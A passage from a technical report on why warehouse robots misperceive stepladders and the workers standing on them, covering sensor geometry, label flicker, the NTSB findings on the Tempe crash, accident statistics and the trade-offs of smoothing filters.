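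As the robot approaches, most of the person then drops out of the picture. Suppose the camera is level and 30 cm above the floor, with the same 56-degree horizontal view as before and an image of 640 by 480 pixels. At a distance of 6 m, it sees up to 2.7 m above the floor, but at 2 m it sees only up to 1.1 m. The whole worker fits into only the first four of the 40 frames. After that the head is missing, then the torso, and by 2 m only the shins and feet remain. Tilting the camera upwards would keep the worker in view for longer, but the camera would see less of the floor.

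A worker above the floor can also upset estimates of distance from a single image. One simple method assumes that a person's feet are on the floor and calculates distance from how far below the horizon they appear:

estimated distance = true distance × camera height / (camera height − foot height)

If the worker at 6 m is on the first step, 25 cm up, the method places them 36 m away. On the third step, their feet are higher than the camera, so the formula gives no valid distance. Another simple method assumes a standard body height and treats a person who looks shorter in the image as farther away. If the top of the worker is cut off, this method would put them at 6.1 m when they are 4 m away and at 10 m when they are 2 m away, so they would seem to move away as the robot approached. A trained model may learn to allow for a cropped body, but it needs examples of people on ladders.

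### Where flicker gives way to blindness

The next table follows the robot towards a ladder directly ahead, using the dimensions above and treating the scanner's beams as thin lines.

| Distance | Gap between beams | Beams that hit one rail | Top of the camera picture | Worker in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 52 mm | none or one | 2.7 m | all |
| 4 m | 35 mm | none or one | 1.9 m | feet to waist |
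| 2 m | 17 mm | one or two | 1.1 m | feet and shins |
| 1 m | 9 mm | two or three | 0.7 m | nothing |

Within the first few metres, much of the difficulty is that detection is unstable. A beam hits the rail in one scan and misses it in the next, the depth image has holes that move around, and the detector's confidence score for a person with an unusual outline hovers near the detection threshold. The robot's motion helps a little because it shifts the beams relative to the rail, so several scans together reveal more than a single scan.

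As the robot approaches, the rails become easier to detect. But at about 1.1 m the worker's feet leave the top of the picture, and the worker can't be detected again while the robot keeps driving forwards. The robot covers the remaining distance in three-quarters of a second. During that time, only a track from earlier frames could indicate to the planner that somebody is there. No part of the worker is ever in the scanner plane, and a detector without a ladder class would miss the ladder in every frame.

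To tell whether the sensors detect something intermittently or miss it entirely, an operator can park the robot at several distances from the ladder and add up a few hundred raw scans and depth images, then move the robot a few centimetres and repeat. A rail that was flickering will show up in the total. If the worker never appears, the robot needs a different sensor or camera angle.

### What follows from each misreading

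If the robot mistakes the ladder for shelving, it will probably treat it as fixed and pass close by at normal speed. That is reasonable beside a rack bolted to the floor, but a stepladder can move, and the worker may lean out beyond its rails. If the robot mistakes the ladder for a pallet, it may assume the obstacle is low and let a wide load pass over it. A robot sent to collect a pallet may even drive up to the ladder on purpose.

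The most direct misreading of a ladder is as free space, because the planner then sends the robot straight ahead and the robot relies entirely on its scanner to detect the rails. From the side, the gap between the front and back legs of a tall stepladder may be wide enough for a small robot to enter.

If a robot detects a ladder but not the worker on it, it misses the main reason for caution. It keeps the distance it would keep from an empty ladder, when it should wait or take another aisle. Detecting the worker but not the ladder also matters if the software expects people to step out of the way.

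### Why a light touch can cause a fall

Contact that would do little harm to somebody on the floor can be serious for somebody on a ladder. Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019) states that the company's LD robots stop completely when something hits their bumpers with a force of at least 67 N, about the weight of 7 kg. A person on the floor would feel a push and could step back.

Such a push would not simply topple a stepladder with a centred load. If the worker and ladder together weigh 90 kg, or about 880 N, and the robot pushes sideways at a height of 20 cm, the force needed to tip them is

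force = weight × distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the base / height of the push

With the centre of mass 30 cm from the edge, this comes to about 1,320 N. But workers lean out to reach things, and when that brings the combined centre of mass to 1 cm inside the edge, 44 N is enough, which is less than it takes to trigger the bumper.

The worker can also fall while the ladder stays upright. A jolt that shifts the ladder by a few centimetres moves the step under the worker's feet before their body follows. A person on the floor would recover by taking a step, but a worker on a ladder has nowhere to step and may have their hands full. A worker who falls 75 cm hits the floor at 3.8 m/s, more than twice the robot's speed. The injury comes from hitting the floor, so limiting the robot's contact force does not limit the injury. Nothing is likely to catch the worker, either. The warehouse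 rules in *LogiScope-VQA* require a harness on aerial work platforms and order pickers, but only a helmet on ladders.

Driving slowly reduces the jolt but does not remove the hazard. According to Omron, LD robots use the scanner's protective fields only above 300 mm/s, or 225 mm/s on some models. Below that speed they still use scanner data to avoid obstacles, backed up by a bumper or a rear sensor that is not safety-rated. When the robot turns on the spot, an obstacle in the path of its rotation does not trigger an emergency stop, so a corner of the robot could hit a ladder beside it.

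### What manufacturers tell their customers

MiR instructs users to keep ladders and scaffolds out of the robot's work environment. Its *General safety precautions* repeat the warning and this instruction, and also list other things the robot cannot reliably detect: drops such as stairs and loading docks, glass or reflective obstacles, overhangs above the scanner, and pallets or other objects below it. A separate notice covers forklift forks and empty pallets.

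Omron's guide has no equivalent warning about ladders, but that is little evidence that its robots handle them better, since they too rely on a safety laser near the floor. Omron sells an additional pair of side lasers for avoiding overhanging obstacles, which suggests that the standard sensors miss some of them. Another robot maker, KUKA, compares transport vehicles in *Autonomous Mobile Robots (AMR)* (2025) and lists detection only at the height of the safety scanner as a drawback.

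According to OTTO Motors, its robot may detect the wheels of a machine but not the body that juts out above them. A ladder leaning against a rack can cause a similar problem, because the gap between them narrows with height. Suppose the ladder touches the rack 4 m up and its feet stand 1 m out. The gap is 95 cm at a scanner height of 20 cm, but only 57.5 cm at 1.7 m, the greatest load height that OTTO Motors allows on the OTTO 100. The widest load allowed is 55 cm. The scanner would measure enough room for 20 cm of clearance on each side of that load, but the top of the load would have just over a centimetre.

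Raised work platforms pose the same problem on a larger scale. Moyer writes that most autonomous robots cannot detect objects at height, and that a robot may drive under the raised platform of an order picker, a truck that lifts its operator to the shelves. The operator may then unknowingly lower the platform onto the robot. For its larger OTTO 1200, OTTO Motors offers two forward-facing 3D cameras that "assist in detecting overhanging objects", which is a weaker claim than saying they detect such objects reliably.

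Ladders are hard to ban in a building where somebody has to change lamps and repair sprinklers, but the manuals' advice on other hazards suggests how to separate this work from the robots. MiR recommends physical barriers, or obstacles that the safety system can detect, around hazards the robot may miss. It tells customers not to rely on forbidden zones drawn on the robot's map, because these are not safety-rated and a robot that misjudges its position can drive into one. The barrier must cross the scanner plane to work. For drops in the floor, Omron requires a barrier at least 190 mm tall and recommends 250 mm because floors are uneven. Tape between posts at waist height would warn people away from the ladder, but a scanner near the floor would detect only the posts.

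## How does a changing label lead to a dangerous movement?

A changed label can cause a dangerous movement only if the software that plans the robot's movements acts on it. Whether a brief change is dangerous depends largely on how designers have connected recognition to speed, steering and the map.

The aisle calculations assume a robot that brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s². It passes people and ladders at 0.5 m/s with 1 m of clearance, and shelves at 1.5 m/s with 30 cm. These settings are invented but plausible. A robot that steers by geometry alone has no separate rules for people and shelves, so label switching would not affect its route.

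### A different speed and clearance for each class

If the detector labels the stepladder correctly in every frame, the robot slows from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s in one second, over a distance of 1 m. If the label instead alternates between "ladder" and "shelf", and the planner uses only the latest frame, the robot brakes for a tenth of a second and loses 0.1 m/s, then accelerates for a tenth of a second and regains it. It reaches the ladder at nearly full speed, although half the labels were correct. If three of every four labels are correct, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s over 2 m instead of 1 m.

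Steering has a similar problem, because each change of label moves the planned path sideways by 70 cm. If the ladder stands near the middle of the aisle, the path may switch sides. With 1 m of clearance, the robot might fit only through the gap on the right, while with 30 cm the left might be the shorter way round. A robot that steers right in one frame and left in the next keeps going roughly straight ahead, towards the ladder.

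Designers can prevent this by having the robot tighten its safety limits at once but relax them only slowly. For example, the planner could use the lowest speed and widest clearance that any label from the last two seconds requires, and keep to one side once the robot has started to pass. The alternating labels would then have the same effect as "ladder" in every frame. However, one false detection of a person would slow the robot for two seconds. The rule also does not protect against a steady error, such as "shelf" in all 40 frames.

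### A new track with no speed

To avoid a moving person, a planner has to predict where they will be, which requires an estimate of their speed. The tracker calculates this from successive positions. If each position has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the frames are Δt apart, a straight line fitted through n positions gives a speed with a standard error of

error = σ / (Δt · √(n(n² − 1)/12))

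If position errors are 5 cm and frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the error in a person's estimated velocity is 0.71 m/s after two frames, 0.16 m/s after five and 0.06 m/s after ten. People walk at about 1.2 m/s, so an estimate from two frames is nearly useless, while one from five is fairly good.

Suppose the worker has climbed down and is walking across the aisle in front of the robot. If missed detections delete the worker's track, or a new label starts a new track, the tracker has to start estimating the worker's speed again from a single position. Some software treats a new object as stationary until it has a speed estimate, so it plans a route past the worker's current position. Half a second later the worker has walked 60 cm, perhaps into that route. If the label changes every few frames, the tracker never collects enough positions for a good estimate.

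A better tracker matches detections by position and motion and stores the label separately, so a label change doesn't affect the track's history. If an object goes undetected for a few frames, the tracker keeps its track and moves it forward at the last estimated speed.

### The Tempe crash

The best documented case of lost tracking history involved a car on a public road, not a warehouse robot. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 test car driven by software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in its *Vehicle Automation Report* and in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System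 and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h (45 mph), and the woman was crossing from its left to its right. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 m. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown), but it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
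|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
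| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. According to the NTSB, this is why the prediction kept returning to "stationary" while the label alternated.

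Those earlier positions would have been useful because the woman's movement was simple. The lane widths in the NTSB's final report imply that she walked about 9 m in the 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 m/s. A straight line through her positions would have led into the car's lane.

Instead, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her, the direction in which she was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, the label changed back to "bicycle", the software predicted that her path lay in the car's lane, and the car could no longer carry out the planned manoeuvre.

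The software had other faults besides label switching. The "bicycle" label lasted for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, but the predicted path was still wrong because the software assumed that bicycles follow their lane. The designers had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continued to label them as a pedestrian. The crash therefore involved both an unstable label and a constant error, since the software failed to recognise a pedestrian in any frame.

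### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. It did this whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

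After the delay, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

Immediate braking within the software's limits would not have prevented the collision. When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact, and stopping at 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 m. By a rough calculation, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only a little, to 50 to 55 km/h, because at 5 m/s³ the braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 36 km/h. The failure to predict her path mattered more than the delay, because it used up more than four seconds in which moderate braking would have been enough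 to prevent the collision.

The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but the NTSB also cites a closed-course test in which a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

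### The human and organisational causes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed this failure to distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up about one second before. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

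The NTSB also found that Uber's group had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The group had no dedicated safety manager and rarely reviewed the videos of its operators. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one.

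The woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of vehicle testing also contributed to the crash. But people crossing outside crosswalks were a foreseeable hazard. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators they had encountered such pedestrians.

### What Uber changed, and what applies to a warehouse

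After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. The software can also now predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppresses braking, and it brakes hard even when braking can't prevent a collision but can make it less severe. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h (25 mph).

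In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. But it also correctly labelled her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before that time, so the simulation doesn't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough without the correct label.

The car was moving more than ten times as fast as the robot in the aisle, which can stop within about 1.1 m and usually has a safety scanner that needs no label. The crash is therefore weak evidence of how often such errors would injure warehouse workers. But the software fault doesn't depend on speed. A robot whose tracker discards a person's history at every change of label would make the same wrong prediction about a worker crossing the aisle. With a similar one-second delay, the robot would travel 1.5 m before it began to brake, which is more than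 its stopping distance.

### An obstacle that disappears from the map

A robot that has correctly stopped for a person can start moving again if that person disappears from its map. Suppose the robot stops 1 m from the ladder. At that distance the worker is above the camera's field of view, so the detector can't find them. If the software deletes a track after two seconds without a detection, the map will show nobody on the ladder. If the detector also has no ladder class and the depth camera misses the rails, the map will show a free aisle, and the planner will send the robot forward. It would reach the ladder 1.4 seconds later, by then moving at 1.4 m/s.

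The safety scanner would probably detect the rails and stop the robot first, but its stated resolution doesn't cover objects that narrow.

A safer rule is to remove an obstacle from the map only after a sensor has measured empty space where it stood. Failing to detect the obstacle doesn't count as measuring empty space, particularly when the obstacle is outside the camera's view. Thin objects can still defeat this rule, because a depth camera may miss a ladder rail and appear to measure empty space there. The map should therefore keep people and ladders in a separate layer that a single depth image cannot clear.

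The robot could also stop farther away. At 4 m the camera would still show the worker from the feet to the waist, so the detector would have repeated chances to find them. If the robot has to stop closer than that, it should stay there until it receives confirmation that the worker has left, or back away and take another aisle.

### How people respond to a hesitant robot

Even if flicker never sends the robot into anyone, it can make the robot's motion hard to predict. If the planner stops the robot for people but the detector finds the worker only intermittently, the robot repeatedly slows down and speeds up. A colleague standing beside the ladder may think the robot has stopped to let them cross, and step out just as it starts to move.

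Amazon's research suggests that people do draw such conclusions. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* reports on five small studies of warehouse staff and mobile robots, including Proteus. When one robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, a participant took this as a sign of good braking and said the robot could probably stop for a person, despite having no information about whether it could detect people. In another study, 20 participants acted out encounters with Proteus, and most groups wanted the robot to stop briefly to show that it had noticed somebody. A robot that stops because of a false detection would give the same signal without having detected anyone.

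Fraune and Knepper note that the robots sometimes mistook reflective floors for objects, and that their safety features made them slow down and stop, sometimes unexpectedly. Workers most wanted consistent motion, with few jerks and no sudden reversing. These are stated preferences from small groups, and the researchers had not yet tested whether robots that moved this way would be safer or easier to work with.

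*Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment on speed and path, in which 56 adults loaded boxes onto a virtual robot in a simulated warehouse. The robot moved at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s, along either a straight aisle or a curved path around the end of a shelf. After each trial, participants rated their surprise and fear from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

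The path significantly affected these ratings only at 1.5 m/s, the speed of the robot in the aisle. At that speed, average surprise was 1.72 on the curved path and 1.28 on the straight one, and average fear was 1.29 and 1.05 respectively. The researchers think the straight path felt safer because people could see the robot better. They suggest straight approaches where possible, and a speed of about 1 m/s for loading tasks.

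All these ratings are close to the bottom of the scale, and the participants knew that a virtual robot couldn't hurt them. Only nine had worked with robots before. The study compared speeds and paths but didn't compare steady motion with hesitant motion, and nobody stood on a ladder. However, Haney and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that sudden changes of speed make people feel less safe and trust a robot less. Feeling safe is also a poor guide to actual safety, as the participant who trusted the robot's brakes shows.

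Designers can avoid stop-and-go motion by making the robot stay stopped for a minimum time after it detects a person, then signal before it moves and accelerate gently. *A Literature Review on Safety Perception and Trust during Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) finds that turn signals and signals projected onto the floor can make a robot's movements more predictable. These signals would help the colleague beside the ladder more than the worker on it, who may have their back to the robot.

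## What do accident records show?

Driverless warehouse vehicles have killed and injured people, but investigators have not blamed a changing label for any of the best-documented cases. In the two deaths most relevant to perception, one in the United States and one in South Korea, simple sensors appear to have worked as designed. Official statistics cover many more injuries, but usually with only a sentence or two on each, which is too little to show what the robot had detected.

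### A driverless forklift in Washington State

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. State investigators describe the death in eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*. The forklift steered by lasers and reflectors placed around the warehouse. If its safety sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstacle, then resumed its task by itself. The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, because the vehicle would then stay still until somebody reset it by hand.

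Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and employees said these strips frequently set off the alarm. Investigators believe the man reached under the raised forks to remove a strip without triggering the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling outside the area that the sensors covered. Once the strip was gone, the vehicle no longer detected an obstacle, so it lowered its forks and crushed him against a wheel cover. A colleague found him slumped over the vehicle, which began to move again before the colleague stopped it.

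This sequence is a reconstruction. The investigators based it on preliminary data and made no final finding about the cause.

If they are right, the sensors did detect the plastic, and the fatal weakness was the restart rule. The vehicle moved as soon as its sensors detected nothing, although they didn't cover the place where the man was. A robot makes a similar mistake if it drives on because the worker on the ladder has left its camera's view.

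The frequent alarms may also have contributed, because workers who repeatedly have to clear plastic from a vehicle have a reason to skip the emergency stop and the manual reset. The investigators advised employers to write the manufacturer's safety rules into their own procedures, train workers in them and carry out spot checks. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) repeats this advice, which relies on workers following the rules every time and does not change the automatic restart.

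Two other warehouse deaths involved automated vehicles, but published accounts give few details about perception. At a food warehouse in Granite City, Illinois, an employee who oversaw the automated guided vehicles (AGVs) died when one pinned him against metal racking, according to MHL News' *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise*. A spokesman for the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) said the agency had "not had this type of event before", as MHL News' *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012) reports.

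The other death happened in December 2020 and involved a turret truck, which runs automatically within the aisles but needs a driver to reach them. Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases* describes how the truck struck a rack at 8 km/h (5 mph) while being switched from manual to automated operation. The 70 m long rack collapsed and killed a worker collecting goods about 60 m away. A vehicle that hits shelving can therefore kill someone far outside the area its sensors cover, although this truck was moving faster than the robot in the aisle.

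### The packing plant in Goseong

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, killed a man who had come to check whether it was working properly. Some headlines, such as Digital Trends' *Robot crushes man to death after mistaking him for a box*, presented the death as a recognition error. They followed early Korean reports such as The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), which cites the Yonhap news agency for the claim that the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from boxes of produce.

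Two days after the death, the police gave a different account, reported in Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* for the Associated Press. The machine was one of two robots that picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Its arms seized the man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. The head of the local investigation said it was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. Another officer, who did not give his name, said its sensors were designed to identify boxes. He said security video indicated that the man had moved near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) also quotes this officer as saying it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

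According to this account, the sensors responded to a real box, but the machine had no means of recognizing the person holding it. The fault is closer to that of a robot that detects a ladder but not the worker on it. It differs from perceptual instability because the machine had no label for people, so no such label could change.

The police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine, but they were still checking for technical defects and safety issues. Human error and poor design can occur together. For example, if a robot starts whenever a box comes near it, an inspector who makes one mistake may have no other protection. Three web searches in Korean found no published outcome of the investigation, so the police's early impressions remain the best available account.

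Kim mentions two other recent accidents in South Korea. A robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan seriously injured a worker, and a robot beside a conveyor belt killed a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek. In Gunsan, as in Goseong, the victim was inspecting the machine and so had a reason to go closer than other workers would.

### Injuries in official statistics

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) identified 77 accidents involving robots in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. This is the main American count of robot injuries that separates fixed from mobile robots.

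| | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Injuries | 66 | 27 |
| Most common injuries | finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso | fractures of the legs and feet |

Mobile robots caused 30% of the accidents, or about three a year. By comparison, OSHA counted 9,034 severe injury reports of all kinds in 2024.

Leg and foot fractures can happen even when a robot has a safety scanner near the floor, where it is well placed to detect legs. Toes stick out in front of the shin and lie below a scanner plane 20 cm high, so a wheel can reach them before the scanner detects the leg. Sanders and colleagues conclude that collision avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities. Their figures don't show how many of the 23 robots had a safety scanner, or whether any of them recognised objects. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related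 Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, point out that earlier studies, including the one by Sanders and colleagues, did not examine robot types and operating conditions in detail.

The count also leaves out many accidents. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same reports for another industry, explains that they contain employers' accounts of amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions. The reports come from only 32 of 54 states and territories, because the other 22 run their own workplace safety programmes. Those 22 include Washington and California, which has a great many warehouses, so severe injuries in either state would not be in the count.

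Suresh and colleagues used a wider source, the insurance claims of injured workers in Ohio. They searched the claims from 2001 to 2020 for words such as "robot", "AGV" and "laser" and found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read each description, and the group accepted 1,076 as involving robots. In 85% of these claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Most of these injuries would probably not meet OSHA's definition of severe, which suggests that the 77 severe accidents are a small part of all robot accidents.

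Three-quarters of the Ohio claims came from manufacturing. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues also cite a count of 41 deaths involving robots in the United States from 1992 to 2017, and most of those robots were stationary. The available statistics therefore mainly describe factory arms and offer little information about vehicles that share an aisle with people.

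Individual reports give a better idea of what happens with mobile machines. In August 2024, a robotic drive unit struck an employee walking on the robotics floor of an Amazon warehouse in Colorado Springs and broke his ankle, according to RecallCheck's *Amazon Fulfillment Center*, a website's copy of an OSHA report. In Georgia in 2017, a worker who had just climbed off a truck was pinned between the truck and an automated guided vehicle (AGV), according to RecallCheck's *Ricoh Logistics Corporation*. At a UPS site in Texas in 2021, a pole carried by an AGV hit an employee in the chest, according to RecallCheck.

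### Injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

The best-known study of injuries in robotic warehouses, *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024), compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones but did not examine unstable perception. It drew partly on records of more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019 and found that robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. *ILR Review* published the study in April 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

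The combined effect on total injuries depends on how common each kind was to begin with. If a conventional warehouse has 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries a year, a robotic one would have 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries at the same percentages, raising the total from 100 to 119. The total would fall only if severe injuries initially made up more than about two-thirds of all injuries. Fewer severe injuries might still justify a higher total, but non-severe injuries can also put workers on restricted duties.

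Burtch and colleagues attribute at least some of the rise in non-severe injuries to faster work. The injuries included strains and repetitive-motion problems, which come from doing the same task quickly for hours. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) puts the productivity gains from automation as high as two- to four-fold. Some workers described picking targets two or three times those at conventional centres, in online comments that informed the researchers' interpretation but that nobody verified independently.

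The machines in the study also had little need to recognise people. IBTimes UK reports that many of Amazon's mobile units carry shelves inside restricted areas. Proteus, which Amazon designed to move among people, appeared in 2022, three years after the study's records end. Robots can also contribute to injuries without misreading an image, for example by bringing shelves to workers faster and so straining their shoulders. The study is therefore good evidence that robots can change the kinds of injury in a warehouse, but it can't show whether unstable perception makes collisions more likely.

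More recent figures for Amazon don't separate injuries caused by robots from other injuries. Amazon told reporters that its worldwide rate of recordable incidents improved by 43% from 2019 to 2025, and its rate of incidents that led to lost working time by 70%. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated that serious injury rates at Amazon's American warehouses in 2024 were nearly double those elsewhere in the industry. Both claims could be true, because the first compares Amazon with its own past and the second compares it with the rest of the industry.

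### The search for a robot that hit a ladder

Three web searches found no report of a mobile robot striking a ladder. The searches did not cover OSHA's full dataset or other countries' records, so they may well have missed such an accident. Such accidents would also be rare if customers followed Mobile Industrial Robots' instruction to keep ladders away from its robots, even if the robots detected ladders badly.

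A search of official records can easily miss an accident involving a ladder or a mobile robot. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "Robot" list 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024. No title mentions either one, but the list cuts off long titles. One entry, for 8 April 2021, reads only "Employee Incurs Concussion When Struck By Robotic Arm While". Its date and industry code match those in RecallCheck's *Wahl Clipper Corporation*, which describes a worker in Sterling, Illinois, who stood on a stepladder to clear a jam from a conveyor. A robotic arm knocked him to the ground, and he hit his head and broke his wrist.

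This is the closest known case to the worker in the aisle, although the robot was an arm, not a vehicle. The severe injury report classifies the accident as a fall, with "step ladders" as the source of the injury and "presses" as the secondary source. The robot appears only in the written description, so statistics based on these categories can miss it. If a mobile robot nudged a ladder and the employer wrote only that the worker fell off the ladder, a search for robots would not find the accident at all.

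A 2024 accident in Kansas City had a similar cause, although it involved no robot. People walking past an overhead door triggered its motion sensor, and the door opened and knocked a man off a ladder on the other side. He fell about 1.8 m and broke his forearm, according to RecallCheck. The sensor correctly detected the people in front of it but didn't cover the man in the door's path.

### What accident records leave out

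Even a complete collection of injury reports would rarely show whether perception had failed. The Ohio claims contain one to three sentences each. According to the Colorado Springs report, the employee was walking when the drive unit struck him. The unit may have had no sensor that could detect him, it may have detected him in one frame and lost him in the next, or he may have stepped out too close for it to stop. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the robot's sensor data, labels and commands from the seconds before impact. The NTSB used such records to reconstruct how the labels changed before the Tempe crash.

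Schoonover and colleagues write that injury databases have no standard codes for robots, so researchers have to search for keywords. In Ohio, more than half of the claims that contained the chosen keywords did not involve robots. Missed cases are harder to count, because a keyword search may not find a report in which an employer calls an AGV "the machine" or "the cart".

Injury databases don't include near misses. If a robot sets off towards an occupied stepladder and only its safety scanner stops it, nobody is hurt, and the event may look like any other stop in the robot's log. Yet investigators could learn as much about the recogniser from such an event as from a collision, and these events are probably far more common than injuries.

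The records also lack exposure, the number of hours that robots spend near people. Without it, nobody can convert a count of accidents into a rate. If 10,000 mobile robots had each worked 4,000 hours a year in the area covered by OSHA's reports, the 23 severe accidents in eight years would mean one per roughly 14 million robot-hours. With 100,000 robots, the rate would be one per roughly 140 million. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, but without the number of robots and their working hours, nobody can calculate how much the risk per robot fell.

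Estimating the risk to the worker on the stepladder requires the number of hours robots spend near occupied ladders. Even the total number of robot-hours would greatly overstate this exposure, because many mobile robots work in areas closed to people and few of the rest often meet an occupied ladder. If that happened during one hour in 10,000, 320 million robot-hours would include only 32,000 hours near such a ladder. A fleet's long record without a ladder accident could therefore include very little time near occupied ladders.

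## How do smoothing and filtering steady perception, and what do they cost?

A robot's software can combine several frames so that one bad result has little effect. The simplest methods average a few numbers, and the most elaborate are neural networks that take a sequence of images as input. All work best on brief errors that are independent from frame to frame. Most also delay the robot's response when something in the aisle really changes.

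### Averaging scores and positions

A moving average replaces each confidence score with the mean of the last n scores:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Averaging a score over n frames divides the standard deviation of its error by √n if the errors in different frames are independent. For the ladder whose score varies around 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a five-frame average reduces the share of frames below the 0.5 threshold from 31% to 13%, and a ten-frame average reduces it to 6%. Averaging helps far less if errors persist from frame to frame. If the errors in any two of the five frames have a correlation of 0.8, the five-frame average still falls below the threshold 29% of the time.

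The average also reacts late. Suppose a person steps into view and scores 0.83 in every frame from then on. If the software counts the earlier frames as zero, the five-frame average passes 0.5 only in the fourth frame, after the robot has driven another 45 cm.

Many programs use an exponential average, which needs only one stored number per object:

new average = a × new score + (1 − a) × old average

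With a = 0.3, this smooths about as much as a plain average of five or six frames. If the smoothed score starts at zero, the person who scores 0.83 passes the threshold in the third frame. A ladder that scores a steady 0.56 passes it only in the seventh, 90 cm after it came into view. Smoothing therefore delays detection most for the objects that are hardest to detect.

Averaging also steadies a jumping box. Chen and colleagues keep the last five positions of each object and average them with weights that form a geometric progression. The drawback is lag. With equal weights, for example, the average of five positions shows where the object was two frames ago. Measured from the moving robot, the ladder comes 15 cm closer in every frame, so the average puts it 30 cm too far away. Converting the positions to map coordinates first removes this error for a stationary ladder, but a worker walking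 at 1.2 m/s would still appear 24 cm behind their true position.

### One threshold to accept, a lower one to drop

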